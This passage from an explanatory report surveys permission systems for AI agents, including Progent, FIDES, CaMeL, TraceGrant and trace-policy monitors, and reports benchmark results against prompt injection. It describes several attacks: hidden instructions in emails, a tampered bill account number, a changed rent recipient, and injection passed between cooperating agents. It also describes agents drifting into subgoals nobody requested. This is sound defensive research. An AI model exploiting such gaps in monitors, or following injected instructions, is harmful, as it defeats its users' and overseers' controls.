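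*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to select which actions a person must approve. The software sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This method depends on the software sorting actions correctly. If it had treated everything in PocketOS's test environment as low-risk, it would have allowed the deletion.

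Anthropic's experiment is a reason to doubt that rare prompts would be enough, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But those prompts looked like all the others. A prompt that appears twice a month is itself a warning, and it could read "this deletes the live database and its backups" instead of showing a command. None of the three experiments tested prompts that rare, so their benefit is plausible but unproven. They are still worth using when a few minutes of someone's attention might save a company's data. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though it made automated review the default.

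Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel a reversible action and a way to undo it afterwards. A user who ignored the countdown would lose little, and the agent would not have to wait for a reply, as it would with an approval prompt.

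## What can a permission govern other than single actions?

An approval prompt covers one action, so the person answering it often can't tell what the action will lead to. A permission can instead limit an agent's total spending, where it may send data, the order of its actions, or the task they serve. Researchers have built systems that enforce such limits, and in the developers' own tests the best ones stopped nearly all attacks. The systems are weaker at capturing what the user wanted and at tracking a combined total across several agents.

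### Rules about each call

Many apps connect to people's accounts through OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. Each app asks for "scopes", or named types of access. Google, for example, has a scope that lets an app send email from someone's account but not read any. That scope doesn't limit the recipients or the number of messages, so it would let the firm's agent write to 400 suppliers or to 400,000 strangers.

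Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9396 in 2023, allows more specific permissions. The app sends a structured description of what it wants to do, such as paying €123.50 to a named merchant. A mail service could use the same format to list permitted recipients. The standard supplies only the format, so each service has to define the details for its own actions and enforce them.

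*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts similar rules between an agent and its tools. A rule might allow "send email" only if the recipient is on the supplier list, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. An ordinary program then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If not, the changes take effect immediately. Otherwise they need approval, either from a person or through an automatic setting.

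Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

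In these tests, the software approved every expansion of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore depended partly on the model not proposing harmful changes. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

Progent is less suited to a limit of one message per supplier. A rule that allows an email to a supplier will allow the same email again a second later, and Progent normally doesn't update its rules after the agent sends an email.

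### Budgets, expiry times and payment mandates

A budget limits the total an agent may use, and an expiry time limits how long it may act. Expiry is easier to enforce because it needs only a clock. OAuth access tokens, for example, are often valid for about an hour, and services refuse them after that. A one-hour limit gives little protection against fast mistakes, since the firm's whole mailing takes about a minute.

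Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, applies both ideas to shopping. Users sign a "mandate" for an agent's purchases. If they are present for the purchase, they can sign for the exact items and price. Otherwise, they can sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline.

A firm that needs office chairs could sign a mandate allowing its software agent to buy 20 chairs by Friday for at most $6,000 in total. The signature would prove what the firm permitted but not how much the agent had already spent. If two shops checked the mandate separately, the agent could spend $6,000 at each. The firm's card issuer could prevent this because it handles all the payments.

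### Tokens that can only get narrower

An agent that divides its work among copies of itself has to give each copy some of its authority. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that authority should only shrink as it passes from a person to an agent and then to sub-agents and tools.

Researchers at Google had introduced a token with this property, the macaroon, in 2014. Suppose the firm's mail service gives the main agent a token for writing to all 400 suppliers. The main agent wants a copy to write only to suppliers 1 to 80, and only until 3 p.m. The signatures are:

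s₀ = H(k, token name)

s₁ = H(s₀, "suppliers 1 to 80 only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "until 3 p.m.")

Here k is a key that only the mail service has, and H is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The copy receives the two limits and s₂. It can add a further limit by calculating s₃, but it can't remove the 3 p.m. limit without s₁, which the main agent kept. The mail service can check the token by recalculating every step from k. The main agent can create the narrower token without contacting the mail service, which is useful if copies appear and disappear within minutes.

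Narrowing each token doesn't necessarily limit the total. For example, five tokens that each allow "up to 100 messages" allow 500 between them. Giving each of the five tokens its own list of 80 suppliers avoids this, since no supplier is on two lists.

### Rules about where data may go

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached when an agent copies or combines the data. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the labels would have followed the invoice records into the ordinary-looking file. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes FIDES, a system whose labels record who may read the data and whether it came from a trusted source. FIDES checks the labels before each consequential action.

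When an agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ann, Bob and Cal may read one document, and Bob, Cal and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cal may read a summary of both. This rule is useful for facts that are harmless until someone combines them. If an agent concludes from a supplier's message and a calendar that the supplier's contact is ill, it could send that conclusion only to people who may read both.

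CaMeL, an influential system also from 2025, adds a division of labour between two models. One plans the task from the user's request and never reads outside material. The other reads outside material but can't use tools. A hidden instruction in an email can therefore change a value, such as an address, but can't add a step to the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before each tool call.

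Costa and colleagues found that, with suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With its checks switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent because how it hides data complicated the work.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES so that the agent knows the rules and can take them into account when planning. Their system, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user might answer one question instead of ten. But if the email contains a hidden instruction, vouching for the email makes that instruction trusted too.

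On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. Kolluri and colleagues treat both systems as stopping all attacks, but this assumes that people refuse every harmful request that reaches them, which the approval experiments make doubtful. Their results on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, are stronger evidence because Prudentia needed no approvals there. Between 15% and 61% of attacks hijacked a basic agent, depending on the model and website. None hijacked Prudentia, which took about as many steps as the basic agent. However, the WASP tasks were simple, such as upvoting a post, and an agent could do them without reading anything untrusted.

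Labels can also miss information that a program leaks by not doing something. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a leak of this kind in CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with a public note that reads "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program leaves the note unchanged, so the note keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the balance.

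Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language and used a computer to check proofs that its labels track such flows. In their test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. With the checks on, CaMeL completed half as many.

### Rules about the order of actions

An action can be acceptable after one series of steps and harmful after another. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a website. The agent may select unreviewed code and may direct visitors to the selected version, but it must record a review in between. A rule based only on the last step must either always allow that step or always forbid it. A trace policy is also based on the earlier actions,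 so it can allow the last step only if a review was recorded.

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only rules whose violation shows at a definite point in the trace and that nothing the program does later could correct. Such a monitor can enforce "Never send a supplier two messages" by stopping the agent just before the second message. It can't enforce "Send every supplier a message eventually", because the agent could always send the missing messages later. With a deadline of 5 p.m., the monitor could detect the failure, but stopping the agent then wouldn't get the messages sent.

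Rules against leaking secrets don't fit Schneider's class either. Whether a run leaks a balance depends on what the program would have done if the balance had been different, and one trace can't show that. A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless runs.

Schneider described these monitors as automata, which have a set of states and rules for moving between them. This automaton allows one delivered message to one supplier, and retries only after a failure:

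| Current state | Agent tries to send | Mail service confirms delivery | Mail service confirms failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Allow, then move to Waiting | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |
| Waiting | Block | Move to Done | Move to Ready |
| Done | Block | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

The firm would run one copy for each of its 400 suppliers, all starting in Ready. In the original mailing, 380 of them would go through Waiting to Done. The other 20 would return to Ready once, so the agent could try again. This would allow all 420 attempts but no duplicate deliveries. A per-call rule couldn't do this, because a retry and a duplicate are identical calls. If a confirmation were lost, the supplier would stay in Waiting, and the agent would have to find out what happened before it could resend.

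*CaMeLoT* checks the agent's whole plan against rules about order before the agent starts. This could catch a bad final step before the agent has done anything irreversible. However, agents often change their plans when something fails, and the software would then have to check the new plan too.

### Contracts for a whole task

A task contract connects each action to something the task requires. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, describe a contract with four parts: what the agent may do, what it must do, where it may get details such as a recipient's address, and how to verify that each step worked. Applied to the supplier mailing, it would work roughly like this:

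1. A model turns the firm's request into a contract before the agent reads any outside material. A program checks that the contract is complete and consistent.
2. The agent reads the supplier list, which the contract names as the only source of addresses.
3. The agent proposes a message. A checker compares it with the contract and issues a certificate that is valid once, for that exact message.
4. When the mail service replies, the checker compares the result with the certificate. A failed message needs a new certificate, and the contract limits how many there can be.
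5. The system accepts the agent's claim to have finished only when it has verified every required message.

The last step deals with the rule that Schneider's monitor couldn't enforce. TraceGrant can't make the agent write to every supplier, but it can reject a false claim that the agent has done so.

Liao and colleagues tested TraceGrant and reran several rival systems with the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The completion rates in this table are for runs without an attack:

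| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | ASB attacks that succeeded | ASB tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Progent | 1.5% | 73.6% | 4.0% | 78.3% |
| CaMeL | 1.5% | 75.3% | 19.0% | 64.0% |
| FIDES | 0.4% | 56.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TraceGrant | 0% | 80.7% | 0% | 80.5% |

TraceGrant raised the average time per task from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds on AgentDojo and from 25.0 to 35.1 seconds on ASB. It also increased token use by 37% on AgentDojo and 25% on ASB.

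These are good results, but the developers of one of the systems ran the whole comparison. The zero on ASB is also less impressive than it looks, because ASB attacks an agent by adding harmful tools, and TraceGrant's contracts exclude any tool added after the task begins.

Liao and colleagues then designed 100 attacks with full knowledge of the defence, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had replaced the account number. The contract correctly named the bill as the source of the account number, so the payment passed every check. An employee who trusted the bill would have made the same mistake. In the other, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. The contract controlled the amount but not the recipient, which the payment tool treated as optional, and the attacker changed the recipient.

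### When an agent sets its own subgoals

Agents often create subgoals that nobody requested. If 20 messages to suppliers fail, the firm's agent might decide to find working contact details, then search payment records or phone the suppliers' staff. Each step could be permitted in other tasks, but the firm asked only for a mailing.

Zhu and Wang's system treats a new subgoal as a request for permission. The agent has to submit it in a structured form, and a checker compares it with what remains of the original contract. The subgoal can't allow more actions or resources, drop an unfinished duty, or substitute an easier definition of success. If the rules or relevant facts change, earlier approvals lapse and the agent needs new ones. The system also checks each action just before it takes effect.

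The test used 48 pairs of workflows, each with one legitimate workflow and one that drifted outside its task. The full system completed all 48 legitimate workflows and stopped all 48 that drifted. A list of allowed actions with no memory let 33 drifting workflows reach a forbidden result. A checker given the whole planned trace prevented every forbidden result but let 11 drifting workflows through. Five of those used resources outside the task, five relied on outdated permissions, and one combined work without the required evidence. Checking a subgoal typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

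Zhu and Wang wrote the workflows themselves, in the structured form their checker needs, and ran the test on their own system. The perfect score therefore shows that the checker follows its rules in these cases. It is much weaker evidence about a real agent, because someone would first have to translate the agent's goals into that form.

### A full permission for the 400 suppliers

The firm could give its agent this permission for the mailing. The right-hand column gives the simplest design that can enforce each clause.

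| Clause | Design that enforces it |
|---|---|
| Write only to the 400 addresses on the supplier list as of 9 a.m. today. | Per-call rule |
| Deliver no more than one message to each supplier. | Trace policy |
| Use the approved text, change only the supplier's name, and attach nothing. | Per-call rule |
| Use the contact list only for this mailing. | Information-flow rule, but only in part |
| Resend a message only after the mail service confirms that it failed, and give the retry the same message number. | Trace policy, with a mail service that won't deliver the same number twice |
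| Stop at 5 p.m. today. | Token with an expiry time |
| Stop and ask if more than 40 attempts fail or an address is missing. | Budget for failures and a per-call rule |
| Stop and ask if anything suggests that the message is wrong or that a supplier shouldn't receive it. | None |

A task contract could hold the first seven clauses together and also check that all 400 suppliers received the message.

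The firm has to apply the checks where messages leave its systems. If it checks only the model's tool calls, it will miss any messages that a script sends directly to the mail service. Shi and colleagues note that a "tool" can be as small as a single request made by code the agent has written, so a system like Progent can check individual requests. This works only if the script has no other way to send email.

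The clause about the contact list is only partly enforceable. An information-flow rule can stop the agent from sending the addresses to anyone else, but not from studying them during the run to guess which suppliers are short of money and then mentioning its guess to an employee who is allowed to see the list.

No mechanical check can enforce the last clause in general. If the approved text contains the wrong postcode, all 400 messages will pass every other check. The firm could add a specific test, such as comparing the postcode with its lease, but only for errors it has thought of. For the rest, it relies on the judgement of the agent or an employee.

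### Who writes the contract?

Few employees would write eight clauses for one mailing. *Progent* lets an organisation, a developer and a user each set lasting rules, with a fixed order of priority, while a model writes the rules for each task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that a model updating them may follow an attacker's instructions. Progent's check for expansions addresses the second problem well if someone reads the proposed expansions carefully, but it can't detect whether the original rules were too broad.

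TraceGrant also has a model write the contract. Liao and colleagues compared 97 of these contracts with versions that one outside annotator wrote and another checked. They found five too strict and none too permissive. Yet the contract for the rent payment left the recipient open, and an attacker exploited that. The comparison may have missed this gap because people writing contracts can overlook an optional setting too.

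An automatic check can find contradictions in a contract but can't show whether the contract matches what the user meant. If an employee writes "tell our suppliers", a consistent contract might include 60 firms that stopped supplying years ago. Zhu and Wang require the principal, or a service the principal trusts, to approve the structured contract. This is still an approval prompt, but only one for the whole mailing, and a firm could reuse a good contract.

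### How much legitimate work do these rules block?

In Liao and colleagues' tests without attacks, every defence reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. The loss on AgentDojo ranged from under five percentage points for TraceGrant to 28 for FIDES and 29 for AgentSpec, which enforces customisable rules about an agent's behaviour. A firm that loses more than a quarter of its agent's work will probably turn the defence off.

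Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair because they match a protected agent against an unprotected one that nobody should leave unsupervised. They measured how many tasks each agent could finish if it had to stop whenever it needed approval. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks. FIDES finished 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. This is the better comparison for a firm that would otherwise require approvals. A firm that already lets its agent act without asking would complete fewer tasks in exchange for safety.

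Defences can also help an agent complete its legitimate tasks while it is under attack. When attacked in ASB tests, the unprotected agent completed 42% of these tasks, and the agent with TraceGrant completed 83%.

### Keeping one total for parallel agents

Suppose five copies of the agent share the supplier list. Two of them look up the same supplier at the same moment, both find the state "Ready", and both send a message. To prevent this, the system must check the state and change it to "Waiting" in one step that no other copy can interrupt. That requires a single shared record that every copy consults before every message.

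Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents and identified limits on combined actions as one of two main gaps. Liao and colleagues leave concurrent agents to future work. Zhu and Wang's system keeps one record and handles changes one at a time, but it must account for every order in which parallel work could happen. Five agents with two steps each can interleave those steps in 10! ÷ 2⁵ = 113,400 ways, and the system rejects any combination with more than 4,096 possible orders. It also allows at most 64 actions in one planned sequence, far fewer than the 400 messages.

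Giving each copy its own 80 suppliers avoids most of the difficulty with the mailing. Dividing money this way wouldn't work as well, because if five copies each get $1,200 of the $6,000 for chairs, one may run out while the others have plenty left.

Agents that exchange data can also weaken one another's protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attacker who hides an instruction in a database. One agent reads the database and passes the text to an email agent, whose planning model reads it directly and sends private information to the attacker. CaMeL's protection depends on the planning model never reading untrusted text, so when one agent passes text to another, it must also pass the label that marks the text as untrusted.

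### What standards bodies are doing

Current standards work focuses on who an agent is and who gave it authority. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in, published a paper on identity for AI agents in October 2025. The paper found that existing standards can handle simple cases within one organisation but are not enough for agents that work across organisations or delegate to other agents. The IETF's OAuth group has been working on "transaction tokens", which carry the user's identity and details of the original request from one internal service to the next. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation.

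This work would make several clauses of the supplier permission easier to enforce, because a mail service could verify whose agent was writing and what the firm had allowed. But it wouldn't by itself keep a total across services.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked permission frameworks for AI agents third in importance among the areas they considered. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents.
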